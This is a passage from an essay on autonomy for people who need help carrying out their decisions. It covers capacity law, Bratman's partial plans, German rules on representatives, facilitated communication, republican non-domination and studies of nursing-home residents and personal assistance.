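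A prompt can fail even when the man has asked for it. If the assistant says it is time for the tablets and he says "later", he may be making a new decision or failing to act on the old one. Arrieta Valero connects such moments with *akrasia*, Aristotle's word for acting against one's own better judgement, which affects healthy people as much as sick people. If the assistant simply obeys, the tablets stay in the packet. Insisting would enforce one of the man's decisions against another, and the assistant would need his earlier permission to do it.

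### Two components or more

Scanlan and Kerridge (2009), in *Autonomy and Chronic Illness*, agree that bioethics has concentrated too much on the cognitive side of competence, but they doubt that the two-component model is new. Several established accounts, including Beauchamp and Childress's, already make the capacity for intentional action part of autonomy. Scanlan and Kerridge prefer to divide autonomy into thought, will and action, much as MacMillan did for her life histories. They argue that the patients Naik and his co-authors describe lack only autonomy of action, since their part in drawing up the plan shows that they have autonomy of thought and will.

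Mr A's case makes this doubtful. He joined in whatever others started, so he might well have helped draw up a plan if a nurse had sat down with him, but that would have revealed very little about his will. Scanlan and Kerridge's other objection is stronger. They argue that Naik and his co-authors use recent neurobiology to explain the sources of executive autonomy and leave out the social side of illness. The man of 76 might follow his schedule without fault, with the same brain, if his wife were still alive and put the tablets beside his plate.

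Arrieta Valero distinguishes five dimensions of patient autonomy: decisional, executive, functional, informative and narrative. *Informative autonomy* is control over who knows what about one's health, and *narrative autonomy* is the ability to give others a coherent account of one's life and present situation. He compares the five to a net in which one falling part can drag down the rest. For a tetraplegic person without adequate resources, for instance, many questions about deciding and planning no longer arise. Ratzka made a similar point about the hours in an assistance budget.

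Informative autonomy has little to do with carrying things out. Narrative autonomy can help interpret a failure, since a doctor who knows that the man of 76 has been careless about tablets all his life will draw different conclusions from one who knows that he used to run a pharmacy. Of Arrieta Valero's additions, the distinction between functional and executive autonomy is the most useful for the dispute with the independent-living position, because the answer depends on which of the two is at issue.

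### A new way to fail

With a second test of capacity, patients who pass the first could still be judged to lack capacity. Enzo, Okita and Asai (2019), in *What deserves our respect?*, object that the new accounts of autonomy could support disrespect towards chronically ill people, or undue interference with them, when doctors apply them. They propose, on Kantian grounds, that clinicians instead respect persons, which means respecting any patient's decisions, behaviour, emotions and way of life, regardless of how well the patient makes decisions or carries them out.

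The worry is reasonable. Mr A lost the decision about where to live partly because he could not plan. Average adherence to treatment is only around half, so many people whom nobody considers incapable would fail if they had to strictly demonstrate that they can carry out their decisions. Arrieta Valero also points out that the available tests mainly serve to detect deterioration in very old people and people with dementia or similar diseases. He writes of "executive diversity", meaning that people plan and carry out decisions in their own way and at their own pace, with apparently no rule for what is normal. He still wants doctors to test, but with tests reworked for a wider range of patients. A fair test would at least let people use the help they normally have, since otherwise everyone who employs a personal assistant would fail it.

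The remedy Enzo and colleagues propose is hard to apply to the very patients in question. They ask clinicians to respect decisions and behaviour alike, but the man of 76 has decided to take his tablets and behaves as if he had decided not to. A nurse would have to leave him alone to respect his behaviour, but fill his pill box to respect his decision. Respect for him as a person rules out contempt and bullying, and it means people should treat him no worse for failing a test, but it doesn't settle what the nurse should do about the tablets.

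People can also come to harm when professionals leave them alone. In England, local boards hold safeguarding adult reviews when an adult with care needs has died or been seriously harmed and agencies might have worked together better. Open Justice Court of Protection's *An awful state* (2024) cites a national analysis in which self-neglect featured in 45 per cent of such reviews, more than any other category. It also cites a 2023 review in Devon, which found that professionals had paid too little attention to mental capacity. The University of Bristol's *Mental Capacity, Self-Neglect, and Adult Safeguarding Practices* recommends that social care practitioners include executive capacity in their assessments. These reviews examine only cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how many people did well after professionals left them alone.

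### What the courts in England and Wales ask

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these assessments in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. The ability to carry out the decision is not part of the test. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to rebut the presumption. The woman with arthritis therefore passes, and in principle so does the man of 76.

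Failures of planning can still count indirectly, through the words "use or weigh". *The Frontal Lobe Paradox* (2025), a neuropsychology blog post on people who have frontal-lobe problems but perform well in interviews, stresses that a person must be able to apply planning and self-control at the moment a decision is required. If the man can explain on Tuesday why his weight matters but cannot apply that knowledge on Thursday, when the scales show three extra kilos, an assessor might conclude that he cannot use the information. The assessor would need more evidence than a full packet of tablets to show this and to show that an impairment is the cause.

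A judgment of August 2025 shows that the Court of Protection, which hears disputes about capacity, can separate deciding from managing. Chambers' *Re W* reports the case of a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability who worked part-time and lived in supported accommodation. The court found that she could decide to have sexual relationships and to marry. It also found that she remained vulnerable and would need support to exercise that capacity safely, but it did not treat this need as a reason to deny the capacity. The case was not about an inability to plan or start things, so it bears on Mr A only by analogy. Karim and Hurst's *Presumption of capacity* explains that in another 2025 case, *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, the court held that refusing an assessment or being uncooperative does not amount to incapacity. A patient therefore does not fail the test merely by declining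 to fill the doctor's pill box.

Even when someone has capacity, English law may require a local authority to look into their situation. According to Spencer-Lane (2024), in *Self-neglect, hoarding, executive functioning and the law*, the authority must make enquiries if it has reasonable cause to suspect that someone with care needs faces abuse or neglect and cannot safeguard themselves. This duty may cover someone who decides well but cannot act, while leaving every decision to them. In practice, help is more closely tied to capacity. *They don’t want them to have capacity*, a study of how agencies in England apply the Mental Capacity Act to adults who neglect themselves, reports that the response people get essentially depends on whether professionals think they have capacity, and that critics describe the Act as misapplied and "used against people". Professionals then have a motive to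 find incapacity when they want to help someone and capacity when they have no time to help.

### Carrying out with support

*An account of personal autonomy for people living with dementia* (2026) draws on the philosophical literature for an account of autonomy that includes decisional autonomy, authenticity and executional autonomy. It compares this account with published research on how people with dementia experience autonomy, and finds all three parts compatible with that experience. Although people with dementia lose the ability to plan and carry out tasks, the review holds that autonomy remains achievable even in moderate to severe dementia, given adequate support from other people.

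The review assumes adequate support, so it shows what is possible with that support. A person whose carers are rushed or absent may have no executional autonomy left. The kind of support also matters. A woman with dementia carries nothing out herself if a carer dresses her, but she may be able to dress herself if the carer lays out her clothes in the order they go on. She would then be carrying out a plan that someone else made, whereas the woman with arthritis had her own plan and needed someone else to carry it out.

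## The view that carrying out a decision means making more decisions

When a woman whose arthritis keeps her from opening a packet of tablets has her aide open it, the aide has almost nothing to decide. Most help leaves the aide more to decide. If the same woman asks for help showering, even an aide who helps willingly and well sets the water temperature, picks where to start, decides how long the shower lasts, and either talks or keeps quiet. The woman makes none of these decisions, and she may not notice that there are any to make.

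On this view, a person who hands over a task always hands over some decisions with it. People who hold it can accept the independent-living argument's first premise, that autonomy is authority over one's own affairs. They dispute the second, that a person can settle what happens without performing the task. Every instruction settles only part of what happens and leaves the rest to the assistant's *discretion*, meaning the choices an instruction leaves open to the one who carries it out. For example, a user's request to an AI agent rarely specifies the means.

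This is not quite delegation. A man who tells his helper to choose a shirt knows which choice he is giving away. The woman in the shower did not intend to give up any choices, but they passed to the aide when the aide took over the washing.

### What "help me shower" leaves open

The choices are not equally important. Suppose that the woman also has little feeling in her feet and gets dizzy when she stands up quickly. She might sort them like this:

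| What the instruction leaves open | How it matters to her |
|---|---|
| Which arm the aide washes first | She doesn't mind |
| Which of two clean towels the aide uses | She doesn't mind |
| Whether the aide starts with her face or her feet | She cares, having washed her face first all her life |
| Whether the aide chats, and about what | She cares, and prefers quiet before breakfast |
| Whether the aide warns her before lifting her arm | She cares, because the shoulder hurts |
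| How hot the water is | Serious, since her feet would not feel a scald |
| How fast she gets up from the shower seat | Serious, since she could fall |
| Whether the aide mentions a red patch on her heel | Serious, since it may be the start of a pressure sore |

Someone else would sort the same list differently. For a man with normal feeling in his feet, the water temperature is mostly a matter of taste, and he might enjoy the conversation. The woman herself may sort the list differently on a morning when she is late. The aide can't tell any of this from the words "help me shower", so an aide who has to guess which choices matter is making a further decision, perhaps the most important one.

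### Why instructions run out

Even if the woman said more, she could not say everything. The philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning explains why people leave such gaps even in plans they carry out themselves. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls people "planning creatures", who decide in advance what to do so that they can coordinate their activities over time and with other people's. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, use this idea to design an artificial agent that must reason in limited time. They add that plans are partial in two ways. A plan may cover some hours of the day and leave others empty. It may also settle an end and leave the means for later, as when someone decides to pick up a book at the bookshop before deciding which route to take or which credit card to use.

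It makes sense to leave parts of a plan open. The longer people deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make their deliberation useless. They also know too little about the future for most details about next month to be worth settling today. But a plan has to be complete enough to act on when the time comes. The shopper at the till, for example, has to choose a way to pay. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality should include a norm to fill in the details of partial plans.

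A woman who showers alone works out the details of her plan as she goes. If she turns the tap, finds the water too hot and turns it back, she would probably be surprised to hear that she had made two decisions. According to Bratman, people who do something intentionally must have intended something, but not necessarily the thing they did. So she can intentionally wash her left arm first even though she only intended to have a shower. When an aide washes her, the aide works out the details, and starting with the left arm becomes the aide's intentional act.

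The details also have to fit the rest of a person's plans. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone who means to spend all her cash at lunch can consistently plan to buy a book, but not to pay for it in cash. She will remember the lunch if she goes to the shop herself, but an assistant may not know about it and could spend her lunch money on the book while following her instruction perfectly.

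Bratman and his colleagues wrote about a single agent who both makes a plan and fills in its details. Extended to two people, their account supports the claim that an assistant will always have something left to decide. It does not show that the person who gave the instruction loses anything when the assistant decides those details, since she would have left the same ones open in a plan for herself.

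### Autonomy in habits and small choices

In *Reassessing Autonomy in Long-term Care* (1990), the philosopher George Agich gives a reason to think that she does lose something. He contrasts *ideal autonomy*, the free and rational choice between options that bioethicists usually discuss, with *actual autonomy*, which is how particular people live day to day. In the ideal picture, a person follows a narrow path and occasionally comes to a decision, such as whether to enter a nursing home. Agich thinks actual autonomy is more like "an open field with no clearly defined alternatives". People spend most of their lives acting out of habit, without experiencing what they do as the result of a decision. He holds that such actions are free as long as the person can identify with them, that is, as long as they fit who the person is.

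In a later book, *Dependence and Autonomy in Old Age*, Agich (2003) adds that the standard view directs attention to dramatic conflicts over rights, so people overlook the everyday encounters between old people and their carers. In *Being an autonomous person with chronic disease*, Ringstad (2016) applies the idea to long-term illness and describes the contrast as one between autonomy as a characteristic of decisions and autonomy as a characteristic of persons.

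If Agich is right, the way the aide washes the woman affects her autonomy directly. The woman gave no instruction about the order, so an aide who starts with the woman's feet does not disobey her. But the woman has washed her face first for sixty years, and she loses one of the routines that make the morning hers. If she lost every routine this way, she could still make all the large decisions in her life and recognise very little of it. More choices of the usual kind would not necessarily help. Agich mentions the outings, hairdressing and bingo that nursing homes offer, and asks whether residents find any of these choices worth making.

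Agich and Ringstad both attach importance to the stories people tell about their lives, because these reveal what people value and identify with. An aide who knows a client and has heard some of her stories will guess right more often about the details, like the Swedish carer who knew which closet held a client's trousers.

Agich's own main example can also be used to support the other side. A woman in a wheelchair needs help with many daily activities and is devoted to a cause called Food for Peace. She stuffs envelopes for the local chapter twice a week, has visitors from the organisation and rejoices when its projects are on television. She does not care whether she has her bath at six on Thursday morning or at two on Friday, because "Not all choices matter to her". Agich considers her a model of actual autonomy, although other people decide much of what happens in her day.

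Ratzka would have disliked her timetable. By setting his bedtime at eight, staff in the German institution also took away his evenings. The same choice can thus be trivial for one person and central for another, and Agich accepts that only attention to the individual can settle which it is. But it isn't always easy to tell by looking, because a resident who no longer minds when she is bathed may care more about other things or may have given up. Agich suspects that a lack of meaningful choice accounts for some of the withdrawal and depression common among old people in institutions, and an observer could mistake this withdrawal for contentment.

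### Messengers and representatives

German private law distinguishes someone who passes on another person's decision from someone who decides on another person's behalf. The *Bote*, or messenger, delivers a declaration that is already complete. Universität des Saarlandes' course text *Stellvertretung und Drittbezug* suggests one could call the messenger a letter on legs. The *Stellvertreter*, or representative, makes their own declaration in another person's name. According to Universität Trier's student handout *Zusammenfassende Übersicht zum Stellvertretungsrecht*, a representative has some latitude over whether to conclude a contract and on what terms, while a messenger has none. Under section 164 of the civil code, as translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)* (2021), what representatives declare within their authority takes effect directly for and against the person they represent.

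If a man sends his niece to tell a dealer that he will take the red bicycle for 300 euros, she is a messenger. If he instead asks her to find him a decent bicycle for up to 400 euros, she is a representative. A messenger needs no judgement, so even a small child can be one (Trier handout). A representative needs at least the limited legal capacity that children in Germany acquire at seven.

In practice the line is less clear. German lawyers recognise a representative "with a fixed route", who still counts as a representative even though their instructions leave no discretion. Course notes from Universität Siegen put department-store salespeople, who have very little freedom to decide, in this group. The Saarland text explains that a go-between's status depends on how they appear to the other party. Samari (2022), in *Entscheidung und Bindung im Stellvertretungsrecht*, a monograph on representatives'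 discretion, finds the whole criterion "diffuse", because lawyers disagree about whose point of view to judge it from and its scope is unclear. Samari separates discretion over the content of a declaration from discretion over whether to make it, and also discusses freedom of style. An aide who helps with a shower has a great deal of freedom of style, even though they have no say over whether the shower happens.

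The parallel is limited because these rules concern declarations, such as an offer to buy something. According to the Saarland text, nobody can represent another person in a purely physical act, such as taking possession of a thing. The law of representation therefore does not apply to washing someone's back. German lawyers also go by appearances largely to protect the other party to a contract, whereas the woman's autonomy depends on what the aide actually decides, however the arrangement looks to others.

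The law does offer a worked-out example of someone who lets another person decide and stays in charge. The man with the bicycle sets the limits of his niece's authority and can normally withdraw it when he likes. If someone with no authority makes a contract in his name, it has no effect unless he approves it. German law treats some acts, including marrying and making a will, as too personal to be done through a representative. These acts resemble the swimmer's ten lengths, which an assistant could not swim for her.

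The law also shows that a person can give a clear instruction, have every right to give it and still be bound by what someone else decided. In an example from the Trier handout, an employee who is allowed to spend up to 10,000 euros on goods for the firm signs a contract for 20,000. The firm generally has to honour the contract, because the seller could not know about the internal limit. The exceptions are special cases, such as when the employee and the seller colluded or the seller could plainly see that the employee was abusing their authority.

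### When the helper writes the message

The employee who spends 20,000 euros presumably knows that the firm did not decide this. But in *facilitated communication*, helpers made decisions for other people while sincerely believing that they were only carrying out those people's own decisions.

Facilitated communication dates from the late twentieth century, when Rosemary Crossley in Australia, and later Douglas Biklen in the United States, promoted it for people who could not speak, many of them autistic. A facilitator steadied the person's hand or arm while the person pointed at letters or typed. Some people who had never used language began to produce fluent sentences this way. If the technique had worked as its supporters believed, the help would have been almost purely executional, because the person would have chosen every letter and the facilitator would only have steadied the hand.

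Researchers found out who was writing by giving the two people different information. In a study published in 1993, the psychologist Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues tested 12 people at an institution in New York State and nine facilitators. The speaker looked at a picture of an everyday object and typed its name with the facilitator's help. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture. In others each person saw a picture hidden from the other, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. If the speaker saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, an answer of "key" would have come from the speaker and "cup" from the facilitator.

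The speakers named their pictures correctly only when the facilitator had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, the only objects they named correctly were those in the facilitators' pictures. The study tested only twelve people and could not show that the method failed for everybody, but other controlled tests had similar results. Scientists and disability organisations now widely reject the technique. The usual explanation is the *ideomotor effect*, in which people make small movements without being aware of them, as they do with a Ouija board. Some of the messages typed this way accused relatives of abuse. The speakers still had not said what they wanted to say, though the people around them thought they had.

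Facilitated communication is an extreme case because the speaker needed the helper's physical support even to give an instruction. A speaker who disagreed with a typed sentence could object only by typing again, with the same facilitator steadying their arm. The woman in the shower can overrule her aide by saying "too hot". An ordinary assistant who settles a few details is therefore far from controlling what the person says.

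But the tests give reason to doubt a helper's account of who decided. They revealed the truth by using questions to which the speaker knew the answer and the helper did not. The facilitators were not lying, so asking them more carefully would not have revealed it. The same method could help with milder cases, such as the Dutch nursing-home resident with aphasia whose husband spent most of the day with her. Someone could ask her which of two outings she would like while he was out of the room, then see whether he later gave the same answer. The personal assistance that the UN committee promises to people who communicate through facial expressions or sounds needs similar care, since an assistant who interprets a frown may give it a meaning the person did not intend.

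### Keeping the choices that matter

Defenders of the independent-living position can grant that every instruction leaves something open, but reply that the person may still control which things it leaves open. The woman can instruct the aide in as much detail as she wishes, give a standing instruction once, such as "always my face first", and correct the aide during the shower or afterwards. On this view, she needs the authority to say which choices she keeps, but she does not need to make every choice herself.

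This reply is good but incomplete. People who shower alone leave most of the details to habit, so nobody should expect a disabled woman to consciously decide every detail of her shower. The Food for Peace volunteer loses nothing by ignoring her bath times, as long as she could change them if she began to care. The reply also explains what went wrong in facilitated communication, where the speakers had no independent way to correct anything.

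Correcting the aide afterwards works better for some choices than for others. The woman loses little if the aide picks the towel, and if the aide chatters before breakfast, she can ask for quiet tomorrow. But she can't undo a scald. She has to tell the aide in advance how warm the water should be and how fast she wants to stand up, or the aide has to ask at the time. She can also keep control only of choices she knows about. If the aide sees the red patch on her heel but thinks it's unimportant and doesn't mention it, the woman doesn't get to decide whether to call a nurse.

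Control over details also takes attention, which nobody has in unlimited supply. Bratman and colleagues face this problem in their design for an artificial agent, which has to decide when a new development is worth stopping for. An agent that reconsiders its plans at every surprise gets little benefit from having plans, while one that hardly ever reconsiders will miss important changes. An assistant who wonders whether to ask or to carry on is in a similar position, and there are four ways it can turn out:

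| | The woman would have chosen differently | The woman would have chosen the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant asks** | She gets what she wants, at the price of an interruption | The interruption was for nothing |
| **The assistant carries on** | She loses a choice she would have wanted | She has her shower in peace |

An assistant who always asks will never leave the woman in the bottom left-hand corner, but the woman will spend the shower answering questions. Her neighbour, who washes without help, gets the water right while thinking about something else. The woman has to put in more effort to have as much control as her neighbour, even if she has complete authority over her assistant. The comparison with an artificial agent suggests why a sensible person might let some things be done differently from how she would like, but it cannot show how tiring the extra effort is in practice.

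Standing instructions reduce the effort by moving most of it to the beginning. After a month, an assistant who remembers them may need little further direction. But the work starts again with each new assistant. It will be lightest for people like Ratzka, who choose and train their own staff and can try to keep them, and heaviest for home-care clients whose agency keeps sending different aides. Those clients may stop explaining the order in which they want their face and feet washed, and an aide who then uses any order will hear no complaint. Experiments have since looked at how much people mind when someone else decides how and when to do something they chose.

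Even a well-trained assistant keeps some discretion, because they have to judge when to ask. For example, a woman who cannot easily see her own heels may sensibly ask her aide to tell her about anything unusual on her skin, but the aide still has to decide what is unusual.

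## The view that control depends on the helper's cooperation

An aide who helps a woman shower has to judge when to ask her and when to carry on. The aide also makes the more basic decision of whether to help at all. Even if the woman gives exact instructions, she won't get washed unless the aide is willing to do it. Some writers conclude that she has less control over her affairs than the independent-living argument suggests. Their two reasons concern how helpers actually respond and what helpers have the power to do.

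*Relational autonomy* is the view that people gain and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. In assistance, this means that a decision someone else must carry out takes effect only when that person acts on it. The woman may decide at seven to have a shower, but nothing changes until the aide arrives, listens and fetches the shower seat. Van Loon and colleagues apply this view to nursing-home residents and describe autonomy as a responsibility that residents share with the people around them.

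Nobody disputes that a person may need a helper to carry out a decision. Ratzka knows that he stays in bed unless someone gets him up. The dispute is over whether an unresponsive helper takes away a person's authority or only keeps the person from using it. A client whose builder fails to turn up one morning still has authority over the house, but if no builder ever turns up, the client controls very little about it. Decisional autonomy includes using one's authority as well as having it, so a person whose decisions never take effect has lost at least part of that autonomy.

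*Non-domination* means not being subject to another's power to interfere or refuse at will, even if that power goes unused. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, which goes back to Roman writing about citizens and slaves. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that slaves lacked freedom in this sense "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give". A slave could do as he liked all day only if his master let him.

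The philosopher Tom O'Shea (2018), in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, applies the idea to disabled people. Following Frank Lovett, another republican, he holds that domination has three conditions. First, a person depends on a relationship, in that leaving it would bring losses or risks, or be impractical. Second, someone else in the relationship has power over the person's choices. Third, nobody controls that power or holds the one who has it to account.

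Republican theorists mostly discuss the power to interfere, whereas a helper who refuses does nothing. O'Shea answers with the example of a patient with a long-term illness, whose specialist team could withdraw treatment if it found the patient difficult. The patient may become meek and compliant even if the team never does so. O'Shea leaves open whether to call this domination, but thinks it can produce much the same relationship.

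### A kind helper whom nobody can dismiss

In a hypothetical case, a man in a remote village cannot get out of bed alone. The municipality sends him the only carer for miles around. In ten years she has never missed a morning, and she does everything the way he asks. He cannot replace her, and the municipality ignores complaints.

On the relational view, he is doing very well, because his decisions take effect every day through someone who understands them. A republican would say that he gets up only with her permission, because he could do nothing if she began coming at ten or made her help conditional on his giving up smoking. The verdicts would be reversed if his assistant were sullen but easy to replace, and followed his orders to the letter without any interest in what he meant by them.

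O'Shea's *Disability and Domination* (2018), which concerns people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities, discusses a similarly kind care worker and gives two reasons to worry about a power that the carer never uses. First, the person often can't be sure that the kindness will last, and may become fearful and deferential. Second, needing permission for things that other people do without asking gives a person a lower status, however freely the permission is given.

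Matthew Kramer, a critic of republicanism whom O'Shea answers, imagines a gentle giant who could tyrannise a community but so dislikes interfering that he lives alone in a cave. Kramer thinks it implausible that the giant's mere existence makes his neighbours less free. The man in the village is in a similar position to those neighbours, since after ten years he has good reason to trust his carer. The objection about fear is therefore weak in his case, but the one about status remains. The arrangement also matters to him practically, because the carer will retire one day and her successor will inherit all her power.

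Republicans also need to avoid condemning all help. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone who can help a person up the stairs can also throw her down them. Similarly, any assistant, even one with a contract, can refuse to lift someone. O'Shea replies that power becomes less arbitrary when a system of review and redress reliably deals with its abuse. Republicans can therefore reasonably demand that helpers have to answer for refusing and that the person has another source of help. Someone who employs an assistant may well have both protections.

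Courts and tribunals offer little protection in daily life. O'Shea uses "micro-domination" for the power to impose many decisions on someone that are each too small to take to a tribunal but together have a major effect on their life. O'Shea quotes a former psychiatric patient who felt the lack of choice most in routine matters, such as when to eat and use the telephone. Nursing-home residents depend on others for many small decisions like these.

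### Three hours with each resident

Van Loon, a nurse and researcher, watched staff and residents make these decisions. She spent about three hours with each of the study's 17 residents, twelve women and five men, in two Dutch nursing-home units. She sat out of their sight during morning care, went along to meals and activities, and wrote down everything she saw and heard. Afterwards, in short interviews, she asked all but two women with aphasia whether things had gone the way they wanted.

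From her notes, van Loon and colleagues identified six ways in which residents kept their autonomy:

- They decided on things and did them without help. One woman put on jewellery, lipstick and blusher with one hand, then chose one of her three perfumes.
- They took an active part in their care. A resident asked a nurse whether her hair was properly combed at the neck, then had the nurse pass her handbag.
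- They transferred autonomy to others, usually relatives.
- They used the spaces they preferred. Some kept their doors open to greet passers-by, while others made even nurses ring the bell.
- They chose how to spend their time. One woman watched documentaries in her apartment to avoid the "twaddle" in the living room.
- They took part in important decisions, such as those about money, medical treatment and moving into the home. One resident got permission to cook for himself after several discussions with the management.

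Van Loon and colleagues conclude that all six worked only when staff, family or friends responded to what the resident wanted. Many failures support this conclusion. One man reached the restaurant late and found that other residents had ordered him macaroni. Residents of his unit could not work the lift buttons without help. But "only" seems too strong for the woman with the perfumes, who needed no one's response to put on her lipstick, though someone may have helped her into her wheelchair that morning.

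In the most serious failure, a nurse woke a resident on a Friday. The resident said that she felt unwell and asked whether she had to get up already. The nurse answered that Friday was her shower day. "I do not want to take a shower," the resident said, and begged to stay in bed. The nurse told her that she could go back to bed afterwards, took away the blankets and tried to put a slipper on her foot. The resident kicked it away, the nurse put it on anyway, and she kicked it away again. Van Loon and colleagues do not report whether the shower took place, but by then the nurse had overruled her.

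The nurse had a reason, since the home offered showers only a few times a week and missing one might have meant a long wait. But the resident had decided to stay in bed, which she could have done without help. Her decision failed because the nurse could move her and she could not prevent it. This is closer to the republican idea of power over another person than to a decision that fails because no one responds to it. The relational view can still explain the case if responding to someone includes accepting their refusal.

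The pleasant mornings are harder to interpret. Residents asked nurses about their children and their shifts, offered them sweets and thanked them after care. Van Loon and colleagues count this as taking the lead in the conversation. A republican might suspect that residents were trying to please people they depended on. One resident's remarks support both readings. This resident depended on the nurses and felt that "you have to behave properly", but would speak up when something was wrong. People also offer sweets to visitors they like, so the notes can't show which reading is correct.

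Residents transferred both tasks and choices to relatives. One woman's daughter-in-law did her washing and ironing. When the woman decided to telephone old friends, her daughter-in-law dialled the number. Another resident let her daughter, who came every day, choose what she wore. "I never have to ask," the mother said. In the interviews, residents explained that their relatives knew their preferences. Van Loon and colleagues describe these transfers as a way of compensating for lost abilities, but one unavailable to people without visitors. The team saw none of the financial exploitation that other researchers have linked to transfers people did not choose.

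Like the carer in the village, such relatives may be kind, but a resident cannot dismiss them. On the relational view, the daughter extends her mother's autonomy by choosing clothes her mother likes. A republican would want to know what happens when the mother asks for a different blouse and the daughter disagrees. Van Loon and colleagues report no such disagreement, which may mean that the daughter would give way or only that the subject did not come up.

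Shadowing can reveal things that residents would not or could not report. A questionnaire might never have uncovered the struggle over the slipper, and the women with aphasia could not have described their mornings in an interview. The interviews added the residents' views on important decisions but little else, apparently because the word "autonomy" was too abstract.

An observer can see a nurse refuse a request, but not the request a resident never makes because she expects a refusal, or what a kind nurse would do if a resident defied her. Shadowing therefore provides much better evidence about how helpers respond than about the unused power that concerns republicans. Van Loon also saw each resident on only one day, and missed seven of the 17 social activities she planned to observe. The staff knew she was there and may have behaved better than usual. Managers chose the units, and both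 were in organisations officially committed to autonomy. The care she saw was therefore probably better than average, if anything, but a nurse still overruled a clear refusal.

### How residents feel, and how well they are

Bigger samples can show whether residents who feel more autonomous also do better. Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*, combined research on 2,668 people in residential care. They calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, using 18 studies for feeling autonomous and eight for feeling controlled.

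| Outcome | Correlation with feeling autonomous | Correlation with feeling controlled |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Psychological well-being | 0.33 | −0.28 |
| Physical well-being | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Willing reliance on staff | 0.39 | −0.16 |

Bradshaw and colleagues describe the correlation of 0.33 between felt autonomy and outcomes as relatively large. Felt autonomy is associated with about 11 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation is 0.27 to 0.39. The interval for feeling controlled is wider, from −0.27 to −0.06.

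The last row matters most for relational autonomy. Residents who felt more autonomous were also more willing to rely on staff, but only five studies measured this. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because good staff might make residents feel freer, and a depressed resident might feel less free whatever the staff do. Bradshaw and colleagues found just two randomised trials. Programmes designed to give residents experiences of autonomy reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other.

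The measures of autonomy are also broad. They draw on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation and well-being, and some include feeling capable and feeling close to other people. The correlation for autonomy support alone, meaning that residents feel heard, respected and empowered, is 0.26, and this figure is the closest to what the relational view is about. None of the figures measures non-domination, since the man in the village could feel entirely free and score near the top.

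Bradshaw and colleagues also collected residents' comments from interviews. One said that relying on staff "depends on how the nurses are". Another said, "of course I am dependent. And that is a feeling of safety." Elsewhere, researchers reported that residents put up with how staff treated them because they were "afraid of being disliked or seen as whiners". Republican theorists expect this sort of deference. But the same researchers heard that staff sometimes snapped at residents, so the fear may have come from what staff had done as well as from what they could do.

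### The money and the power to dismiss

Supporters of independent living can accept most of this evidence and argue that such failures are why the person who needs help should control the money and be able to dismiss the helper, as Ratzka's conditions require. The nurse with the slipper worked for the nursing home, and the resident could neither dismiss the nurse nor take her own money elsewhere. An assistant employed by the person she helps could expect to lose her job for pulling off that person's blankets.

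Republican theorists have good reason to agree. De Wispelaere and Casassas (2014) argue in *A Life of One's Own* that republican theory suits the concerns of the disability rights movement. Sépulchre (2022), in *Disability, Justice and Freedom as Non-Domination*, uses the theory to present disability rights as a matter of justice instead of charity. O'Shea recommends an unconditional basic income because people can more easily leave a bad relationship if their income does not depend on it. Cash for assistance similarly makes it easier to leave a helper. Non-domination thus qualifies the independent-living claim more than it contradicts it, by adding that a decision remains fully the person's own only if arrangements make the helper answerable for refusing.

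A helper could also answer to someone other than the person being helped. In Finland, Moilanen and colleagues asked experts who should promote the autonomy of older people in residential care. The experts divided the responsibility among five groups, all of them professionals, from care staff and their managers up to national supervisory authorities. They also wanted channels for reporting unethical treatment. O'Shea doubts that complaints procedures are enough, because the person who complains has to wait while others act. A complaint would take too long to help a resident who wants to stay in bed that morning.

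In a European survey reported in *What is good personal assistance made of?*, Teodor Mladenov (2019) asked people who use personal assistance and their allies to score 138 features of assistance schemes from −3 (greatest hindrance to users' choice and control) to +3 (greatest help). He received 54 replies, 35 of them from users. Being able to choose one's assistants scored highest, averaging about 2.4. Having a provider appoint them without involving the user scored lowest, at about −2.3. Being able to dismiss assistants came ninth, at about 2.2, slightly behind features such as deciding the times of assistance and being able to appeal against a needs assessment.

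Respondents agreed much less about money. Schemes that provide a service instead of cash averaged only about −0.6, and individual scores varied widely. Competition between providers, which Ratzka favours, received 27 positive scores and 17 negative. The survey therefore supports choosing and dismissing assistants more clearly than holding the cash.

It is still a survey of the movement's own opinions. Mladenov sent it to 1,978 members and newsletter subscribers of the European Network on Independent Living, an advocacy organisation, and fewer than 3 per cent replied. All but two respondents were affiliated with disability organisations. Many had direct experience of personal assistance, but their scores cannot show that assistants respond better to people who can dismiss them. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project then built a 61-item checklist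 from the survey and used it to assess schemes in eight countries. Those assessments measure how far schemes have the features that respondents valued, so they don't test whether the respondents were right.

*Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* (Moilanen, Kangasniemi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies. In one, people in institutions felt they had more choice than people who received care in their own homes. Care at home need not give the client control over the carers, so this finding mainly suggests that living at home is not enough, even though it seems to weaken the case for moving people out of institutions. In another study, of 412 residents of assisted-living facilities in the United States, policies designed to increase choice improved residents' experience of autonomy, so facilities can apparently do some good without giving residents control of the money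 for their care.

None of these studies compares people who hold the money and can dismiss their helpers with similar people who merely have good staff, so the reply rests largely on its explanation of what went wrong and on the experience of users such as Ratzka. The explanation fits the struggle over the slipper well, but it fits the mother and daughter badly because few people would want to threaten a daughter with dismissal over a blouse.

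Dismissal also works slowly. If an assistant refuses to lift a man out of bed one morning, dismissing her won't get him up. He needs a replacement, and if wages are too low to attract one, he may put up with bad treatment from the assistant he has. In O'Shea's terms, leaving the relationship still costs him a great deal. A reserve assistant who can come at short notice might protect him better than the right to dismiss.

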